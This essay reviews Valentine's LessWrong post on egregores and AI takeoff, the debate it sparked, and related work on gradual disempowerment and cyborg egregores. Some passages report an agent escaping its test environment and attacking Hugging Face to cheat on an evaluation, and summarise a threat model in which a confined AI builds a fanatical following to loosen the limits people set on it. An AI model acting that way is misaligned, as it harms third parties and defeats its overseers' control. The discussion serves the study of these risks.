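Such an agreement might also affect the AGI's goals, so the third commenter's "no" is too strong. A company's aims could survive in an AGI if its goals come from what its makers asked for, though it matters little which company trained it if they come from accidents of training. Valentine himself imagines a company that builds an AGI to "maximize profit". That would be the closest thing to an egregore moving to chips, but the AGI would inherit only a goal from the company.

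### Later announcements of takeoff

Three years after Valentine's post, Sam Altman, the head of OpenAI, made almost the same claim in *The Gentle Singularity* (June 2025), writing, "We are past the event horizon; the takeoff has started." But his reasons were about software. He wrote that AI systems were already smarter than people in many ways, that some scientists said the tools made them two or three times as productive, and that researchers were using AI to build better AI. He called this a "larval version of recursive self-improvement", while admitting that no system was yet rewriting its own code unaided. He came closest to Valentine when he described social media feeds as misaligned AI because they exploit people's short-term impulses against their long-term wishes, but even there he blamed an algorithm.

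Quiroz-Gutierrez (2026) reports in *Sam Altman thinks the singularity is already here* that by July 2026 Altman was saying the singularity had arrived, and that Elon Musk agreed. An agent running on two OpenAI models had just escaped its test environment and attacked another company, Hugging Face, to cheat on an evaluation. The analyst Brian Jackson was unconvinced. He said that a singularity would also require AI to set its own goals and sustain itself, whereas this agent was pursuing a task that people had given it, and OpenAI could still shut it down. If they are agents at all, Valentine's egregores would meet Jackson's criteria better than OpenAI's agent did. Quiroz-Gutierrez also notes that if the change is as gradual as Altman believes, each new ability can be taken as another sign that it has come, and Valentine's version has the same weakness.

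Some LessWrong users have argued about takeoff in more careful terms. One pointed out that world output has not doubled in four years, or visibly changed at all because of AI, and concluded that takeoff in Christiano's sense has not begun. Another replied that it has begun, but under conditions nobody had modelled. Current systems beat most people at some things, fail at others, and already speed up programming and mathematics, whereas people used to expect a single moment when machines reached human level. The first user answered that Christiano expected the world to be transformed before AI became incredibly powerful, so if takeoff is under way while the world is still this ordinary, Christiano would call it fast.

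The best evidence for the capability argument is AI's role in AI research. Benzinga's *Anthropic Raises AI Risk Concerns* (2026) reports that by August Claude was writing a "large majority" of the code that Anthropic added to its production software. Claude's judgement has also improved. The Next Web's *Anthropic says Claude writes 80% of its own code* describes an experiment in which Claude and human researchers each chose the next step at difficult points in real projects. Claude's choice was at least as good as the researchers' 51% of the time in November 2025 and 64% of the time by April 2026.

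AI has sped up research less than this might suggest. METR (2026), a non-profit that tests AI systems, cites researchers' own estimates that AI makes them about two to four times as productive, but advises a great deal of caution about these estimates. According to Benzinga, Anthropic did not yet believe in August that AI had doubled the speed of its research. AI could write most of the code and still have this modest effect, because writing code is only part of research. Suppose it were 40% of the work. If AI did that part instantly and people did the rest at their old pace, one step after another, research would be only about 1.67 times as fast (1 / 0.6).

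Progress itself has sped up, though. Epoch AI's *Have AI Capabilities Accelerated?* (2026) fitted several curves to four measures of capability and checked how well each curve predicted results left out of the fit. Three of the four measures showed strong evidence of acceleration. METR tracks the length of tasks AI can reliably complete on its own. The Next Web reports that this length has been doubling roughly every four months, down from seven.

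So there is now a good case that a takeoff in the ordinary sense has begun, or is about to. Valentine shouldn't be credited with predicting it, because the evidence concerns machines that improve machines and would look the same if egregores did not exist. A slowdown in the progress measured by METR or Epoch AI wouldn't have refuted him either, because he said his kind of takeoff was already happening when the best language models could barely write a working program.

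### Work closer to Valentine's claim

Other writers share Valentine's concern with large social systems that escape human control. In *Gradual Disempowerment* (2025), Kulveit, Douglas and colleagues argue that people could lose their influence without any sudden takeover by a machine. The economy, culture and states serve human interests partly because people vote and choose what to buy, and partly because these systems need human workers and thinkers to function. As AI takes over that work, both kinds of control weaken.

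Kulveit and colleagues make Valentine's point about leverage, but with a different starting date. They argue that institutions have stayed more or less tolerable because they depend on people, and that the danger grows as AI removes that dependence. Valentine counts the period of dependence as part of the takeoff. The paper's version is easier to check, because one can measure how much of an institution's work still needs people. The resemblance doesn't show that they drew on his essay, since anyone who thinks about why rulers need subjects might reach the same idea.

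*Ontology for AI Cults and Cyborg Egregores* (Kulveit, 2025) compares a memeplex to a set of genes and an egregore to the animal they build. Only some memeplexes build an egregore, by becoming coordinated enough that it helps to treat them as having beliefs and goals. This is a stricter standard than Valentine's list of examples suggests. A "cyborg egregore" runs partly on human minds and partly on AI, often through a chatbot persona that spreads between users. It might be good for one of these hosts and bad for the other. Kulveit can also imagine egregores that run almost entirely on AI.

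If that happened gradually, an egregore could move from brains to chips, as Valentine's essay suggests, though his comments deny it. Observers could track the move by asking how much of a group's thinking its AI members do. Kulveit does not say that any large movement has made much of this move. A reply beneath the post, apparently his, rejects the story that OpenAI's model GPT-4o recruited devoted users in order to survive, calling it possible but "mostly not what we see now".

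A week later, a LessWrong user described an AI that creates an egregore, reversing Valentine's account, in which egregores create the AI. *The Memetic Cocoon Threat Model* (KAP, 2025) imagines an AI that is confined to a large data centre and too cautious to seize power by force, so it builds a following. It offers believers a quasi-religious message and moderates an economic one, and it hints to the powerful that resistance is useless. As public values shift, people change the limits they want to place on the AI. KAP calls the scenario very uncertain and makes it depend on AI staying at a moderate level of ability for a long time. The post also assumes that 25 to 30% of the public will readily take up fanatical beliefs, and supports this only with a general appeal to history.

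KAP's post links to Kulveit's ontology, but neither post discusses Valentine's essay. LessWrong lists all three under "Egregores", which shows only that they share a subject.

Neither post reports an experiment. One could test whether AI agents copy a habit from one another, such as cheating on a task. If they did, a meme would have spread without human hosts, but it would not be an egregore, because a habit has no goals and does not defend itself. A closer test of Valentine's idea would be to introduce a human ideology into a network of AI agents, remove the people, and see whether the agents kept the ideology and began recruiting others to it.

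## Is technical alignment research the wrong level?

Valentine's practical claim, that people who try to align machines are working at the wrong level, divided commenters more than anything else in the essay. It doesn't depend on egregores being able to think, because confused people and badly run institutions can ruin research on their own.

### From common will to alignment in first person

Valentine claims that a united world would find alignment just another problem to solve. He thinks the same of ageing and of cryonics, the freezing of dead people in the hope of reviving them. He also says alignment needs mathematics and programming beyond any individual, and compares this to the four colour theorem. The theorem says four colours are enough to colour any flat map so that neighbouring regions differ, and its first proof, in 1976, relied on a computer to check a great many cases. Alignment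 therefore needs large groups, and he expects individuals who try to act on that scale to end up serving some group's egregore.

Valentine then asks who is aligning the AGI, and to what. He thinks egregores have shaped researchers since childhood, through schools, parents and the wider culture, until the researchers defend their self-image as if it were their body. In his view, anyone who hasn't noticed this will align a machine to whatever suits that self-image.

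Valentine explained the point more fully when Kaj Sotala questioned it. To treat alignment as a technical problem, a researcher has to picture an AI, "human values" and some process that connects them. But the values in the picture are only a description, and the person who actually cares about things is outside the picture. Valentine expects Goodhart's law to apply wherever the two differ. Adding "consciousness" to the list of things people value only makes the description longer. The only remedy he sees is to notice directly, in one's own experience, that awareness and caring are inseparable, which is what he means by alignment in first person.

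Someone asked what this would involve for an AI that has to transform the world without killing everyone. Valentine declined to go into detail and offered a meditation puzzle about what a person knows before thinking that the sky is beautiful. He said he was less sure of this part than of the rest and had considered deleting it.

The worry about descriptions is a good one, and many technical researchers share it. An AI trained to satisfy a description of human values may satisfy the description and miss the values. But a researcher's insight doesn't solve this, because the machine still has to learn from something such as instructions, examples or ratings, which are also descriptions. An engineer who becomes clear about his or her own values also learns little about what several billion other people value. Inner work might help people choose what to tell a machine, but they would still need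 a technical way to tell it.

### Valentine's Friendly egregores

Valentine thinks fostering Friendly egregores is easier than building aligned computers, and a reader asked him for existing examples. He began with "the art of knowing", the sincere curiosity that gave rise to mathematics and science. He distinguishes it from scientific institutions and their official methods. He added mettā, the Buddhist term for loving-kindness without exceptions, and the clarity that can follow a serious loss. He also cited the training culture of Brazilian jiu-jitsu and mixed martial arts, where clever talk can't change whether a hold forces an opponent to give up.

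His one political example was the right to a voice in any government that has power over you. He thinks corporate lobbying, private companies' control of online discussion and "cancel culture" are eroding this right, and he sees harm to it as the main risk of "wokism".

In Valentine's account, Friendly egregores spread because people can see that they are useful. They need hardly any social pressure, and they loosen people's attachment to an identity. For example, someone who has worked through the proof of a theorem doesn't need to care who else believes it.

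These examples have little in common with communism or QAnon. Loving-kindness has no members to recruit or opponents to defeat, and it's hard to see how it would act as an agent. The list reads more like a set of good habits, which anyone could recommend without believing in egregores. Science is the best evidence that people can foster such a thing on a large scale, but it took generations to become established, and Valentine suspects that time for AI may already have run out. Science also produced nuclear weapons and the research that leads to AGI. An egregore can apparently be Friendly in his sense, devoted to truth and good for its hosts' minds, and still bring about the disaster he wants to avoid.

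### Scott Alexander's objection

Alexander judged the proposal by the records of the six people he thought had contributed most to alignment. Yudkowsky and Christiano had contributed directly, the philosopher Toby Ord and Katja Grace of AI Impacts through theory, and Sam Bankman-Fried, then head of the cryptocurrency exchange FTX, and Holden Karnofsky of Open Philanthropy indirectly. He wrote that all six focused mostly on object-level questions, meaning the problem itself rather than how one thinks about it. They understood their own biases well, but had learned to do so through natural intelligence, good scientific work and conversation with other curious people. As far as he knew, none of them had made a point of fighting egregores, awakening to their own mortality or rebuilding their identity, and most would dislike talking in those terms. He also did not expect them to be better than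 average at plumbing or moving trucks, Valentine's tests of a clear mind, except through general ability.

Alexander had also noticed a negative correlation between success and talk of rationality training more exotic than a top economics department would offer. The more people talked about it, the more they turned inward, quarrelled and failed to achieve much. Perhaps talented people don't need such training, but he doubted it, because the best athletes all train hard however gifted they are.

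Several commenters thought Alexander had described the six wrongly. One accepted his description of three of them but pointed out that Ord works on influencing governments and public opinion, that Yudkowsky has written mostly about how to reason and be a good person, and that Bankman-Fried was active in politics. Another commenter, adamShimi, objected to calling either Yudkowsky or Christiano object-level, because both think constantly about which questions to ask and which framework to work in, as Galileo, Darwin and Turing did when founding new fields. But he added that he meant the philosophy of science, and not necessarily the "more hardcore stuff" in Valentine's post. His correction therefore does little to support Valentine's argument, since choosing good questions is an ordinary part of technical research.

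The commenter who defended Ord's political side also disliked arguing from high-status names, because any reply can look like an attack on the people named. Bankman-Fried illustrates another weakness of the method. One participant could not recall him funding any alignment work. FTX collapsed eight months after the post appeared, a jury later convicted Bankman-Fried of fraud, and a reader came back to suggest that the passage about him might need revising.

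Six names would be weak evidence even if Alexander had described them all correctly. If nine in ten people who work on alignment have never tried anything like Valentine's inner work, then six picked at random would all be people who haven't tried it about 53% of the time (0.9^6), whether or not it helps. Testing whether it helps requires comparing how often people who have done it succeed with how often others do. Alexander makes that comparison when he mentions a negative correlation, but only from memory.

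Valentine accepted the negative correlation. He wrote that he had watched it happen at CFAR and that it was a major reason he left. But he thought the rest of the objection supported him. He argued that stupefaction cuts people off from object-level reality, so he would expect the best contributors to be people who stay in touch with it. He bet that Karnofsky, Yudkowsky and Christiano would do far better than average at working out how to clear trucks from a city, and said he would worry about their alignment work if they didn't. He also argued that LessWrong exists because Yudkowsky was horrified by his own past stupidity and worked hard never to repeat it. He thought Alexander was objecting to his style, since he saw every technique for removing a bias as already a way of fighting egregores.

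That translation weakens Valentine's argument considerably. If ordinary care about one's own errors counts as fighting egregores, then competent alignment researchers already do it and have no reason to think they are working at the wrong level. Alexander made a related point about Yudkowsky's essays, which he finds useful because readers watch someone reason well about a hard question and learn to do it themselves. Readers don't need to settle their views on free will or death before they can do good work.

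### What the post asks people to do

Alexander still could not see why fighting egregores wouldn't be another distraction from the object level. He asked what people should do if everything in the post were right.

Valentine said he was describing a problem, not proposing a programme. He had hoped for more in 2016, but no longer expected anything from a LessWrong or CFAR project to counter stupefaction. He thought such a project would only be stupefied in a different way. His nearest thing to a solution was to look at the question and admit that one cares about the answer and doesn't have it.

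A few days later another commenter tried to answer for Valentine, starting with the claim that memetic forces precede AGI, which Alexander had called meaningless. The commenter distinguished three scales of influence. One person can decide what to have for lunch but not who becomes president, which a popular movement may be able to decide. No movement can persuade people to stop eating altogether, because its followers would die and few others would join. On this reading, aligning AGI is like choosing a president. A few people in a basement can't do it unless the surrounding culture supports them, just as nobody could have run an openly gay cannabis shop in most places a few decades ago.

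The commenter conceded that fighting egregores is also a task on the scale of gods, but said a person can see what is true, including that they might not be able to solve the problem, and then decide what to do. Telling people what they "should" do, the commenter argued, makes this harder to see. According to the commenter, Valentine's post never uses the word. Valentine was delighted to hear this because he hadn't noticed. He said of the whole reply, "I feel seen", and added that people don't have to answer the question to help Friendly egregores, as long as they sincerely ask it.

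This gives the slogan a definite and plausible meaning, since culture does limit what small groups can achieve. But it doesn't favour inner work over technical work. A single voter can't choose a president, but individual votes together decide elections. Similarly, thousands of people can each contribute a proof or an experiment without any of them having to align an AGI alone. Alexander had also already pointed out that some of the site's readers can influence what AI researchers do, so their opinions about it have some effect.

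In a separate LessWrong discussion, one participant suggested a more practical approach, which was to study the coded behaviour that holds an egregore together, such as dog whistles, performative lies and the mockery of people who fail to enforce a norm. They thought that with enough theory, somebody might find words that would persuade most AGI researchers to stop. But they guessed that this might be about as hard as "solving biology", and were working on ways to enhance human intelligence instead.

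### Movements that try to escape bad memes

Another critic predicted that the post's advice would backfire. The critic wrote that movements to improve people's rationality or the long-term future have a poor record, but can at least point to particular actions supported by evidence. In the critic's view, movements that set out to free their members from society's bad memes, and expect to solve everything else afterwards, have never succeeded, and nearly all of them end up "possessed by worse memes".

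Another participant replied by citing the scientific revolution and the Enlightenment as successes. The critic answered that the scientists wanted to know how objects fall or how animals evolved, and developed good habits of thought in the attempt, without first trying to escape from society. The other participant thought some of them must also have reasoned more generally, and concluded that the Bible was a poor way to explain everything and that they needed a method.

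In 1620 Francis Bacon listed the "idols" that mislead the human mind and urged people to clear them away, which is close to what Valentine wants. Bacon made no major discovery himself, but the founders of the Royal Society admired him and spent their meetings on air pumps and dissections. A general programme for clearer thinking can therefore do good when people apply it to specific problems where they can see their mistakes. Valentine's explanation of why superforecasters stay sane also supports this.

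The critic's rate of zero is only an impression, since the critic listed no movements to calculate it from. Still, it is consistent with Valentine's experience at CFAR and with one response to his post. An enthusiastic reader wanted the post to lead to something religious and "extremely missionary". Valentine flatly disagreed, saying that good memes almost never push themselves onto people.

### Can technical thinking stay clean?

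Sotala agreed that egregores prevent coordination, but thought technical work might be fairly safe from them. A researcher can ask what kind of value system a brain has, and what an AI would need in order to understand it, without taking a position on any particular value. When technical subjects become political, experts tend to be affected less than everyone else. Climate scientists, for example, agree about climate change much more than the public does. Sotala even thought it possible, though not certain, that researchers would build an AI that removes irrational egregores from people's minds. None of them would be alarmed, because each egregore would have convinced its host that it was rational.

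Valentine replied with his argument about first and third person, but allowed that he might be wrong, in which case technical work could catch egregores in a blind spot. Another participant accepted that detachment protects people but thought it also removes useful knowledge. A doctor treating a relative may panic and order a useless procedure, but may also know whether the relative will keep up with physiotherapy, which matters in deciding about surgery. The participant advised practising on oneself first, as an engineer might test a scale model before building a full-size helicopter.

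Sotala's defence requires only that some alignment questions have answers a biased person can check, and many do. Two researchers from hostile political camps can run the same test on the same model and get the same result. His defence is weaker on the choice of questions, since a company may prefer research that helps sell its product.

### The technical problem remains

One of the longest exchanges began with a commenter who agreed that social conditions matter at least as much as technical ones, but rejected the idea that technical alignment is nobody's job. The commenter argued that economic incentives make a dangerous AGI likely by default, and that the research may take a long time because each step depends on earlier ones. They compared it to painting, in which cubism could come only after perspective. If the world's fate depended on progress in art, they wrote, people would need to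 keep working on art "even if we weren't pure of soul".

Valentine conceded more than the essay suggests. He agreed that there is a technical problem and that it takes intelligent effort over time, and he told anyone who wants to work on it to go ahead. He used "not our job" to mean that no individual controls the outcome. He uses "responsible" only for what a person can choose, so a toddler having a tantrum isn't responsible for calming down. He was mainly criticizing people who use fear of death to push themselves and others into collective action, which he thinks makes everyone stupider.

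The commenter agreed about the fear but wanted to keep the idea of a role, as when two people carrying a table each take one end. They also worried that Valentine's distrust of "should" could teach people to distrust their own reasoning, even though a nagging sense of duty often contains something they care about. They thought the essay conflated two questions, since a theory of alignment would change what happens if somebody found one, even though most people can't solve alignment by deciding to. Valentine thought that trying to have a few people outwit all the egregores with one key idea had been worthwhile twenty years earlier but was no longer realistic.

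He also argued that the social problem comes first even if solving it teaches nothing about machines. A commenter who supported him wrote that the world has avoided nuclear war because the American government of 1945 was reasonably well aligned with human values, not because technicians kept perfect control of the bombs. On this view, an effort to align humanity would at worst leave the world a better place. But a bomb has no goals, so a decent government already has most of what it needs to handle one safely, which is not true of a misaligned AGI. The effort would also take people and money, so its worst case includes losing whatever they would otherwise have achieved.

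Another admirer of the post drew the opposite conclusion. This reader argued that if people's minds are full of hostile egregores, aligning people means contending with influences that are already established, whereas a new kind of intelligence hasn't been shaped by school or toxic media. Companies such as Uber prosper in a similar way, by getting around old rules instead of reforming them. But developers train today's language models on enormous amounts of human writing, including propaganda, so the models don't start free of those influences. Developers can at least retrain a model and test it thousands of times, which nobody can do with a country.

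### Awareness and political will in 2026

Valentine's fourth premise is that the world lacks the will to deal with AI because people can't look at the danger steadily. In July 2026, more than 1,100 employees of AI companies signed *Pacing the Frontier*, an open letter asking the US government to support an international effort on tools to "deliberately pace" automated AI development. These employees had evidently looked at the danger, although Valentine's account would lead one to expect clever people whose pay depends on the industry to explain it away.

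Law has moved more slowly. By December, members of Congress had put forward three major bills on advanced AI, but none had become law.

Awareness has grown greatly without yet producing binding coordination. This supports half of the premise, since will does seem scarce among governments and good research alone won't supply it. But the signatories' difficulty is closer to that of Alexander's fish farmers than to stupefaction, because an employee or company that sees the danger clearly and slows down alone may fall behind. A few months is also a short time for any legislature, and an open letter is much easier to sign than a treaty.

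The commenter who defended technical work had foreseen part of this in 2022. They argued that even if 90% of the world agreed about AI, the other 10% could still cause a disaster by continuing with money from discreet investors and hiding their work as people hide income from the taxman. Ageing and cryonics are different because no small group of competitors imposes a deadline on everyone else. Valentine found such a world hard to imagine, since the 90% would notice the rest and cut them off. But noticing them requires technical ways to detect large training runs and measure what a model can do, and the 2026 letter calls for tools as well as agreement. Some technical work therefore has to come before the political solution that Valentine puts first.

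### How readers received the post

Many readers were delighted. One told Valentine he was "200% right", and another, who described ecstatic experiences of possession, was glad to see somebody take spirits seriously. A third praised the post's emotional force but wondered how LessWrong's own project was not just another egregore.

More often, critics agreed about coordination but disliked the language. The commenter who had defended Ord's political side said the post's wording put them off engaging with it. Yet they also expected the world to keep dragging alignment research into fights with rivals, recruitment for the big AI companies and appeals for money, which is much of what Valentine fears. The commenter who raised the mutation-rate objection ended up, by their own account, objecting mostly to the aesthetic and to some less rigorous claims. They offered a plain version that leaves out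 superintelligence and takeoff. In it, people check their heads for ideas that affect their behaviour in ways they dislike, and spread a useful idea before tackling a global problem with a small group. Nobody in the thread objected much to this version.

The same commenter had put their doubts in a separate comment because the post's moderation setting scared them. LessWrong lets established authors choose how strictly to moderate their posts, and Valentine had chosen "Reign of Terror", which lets an author delete anything they consider counterproductive. Valentine answered this critic at length and politely, as he did most of the others. But the setting may have deterred other readers from commenting at all, which would make the post look somewhat more popular in the thread than it was.
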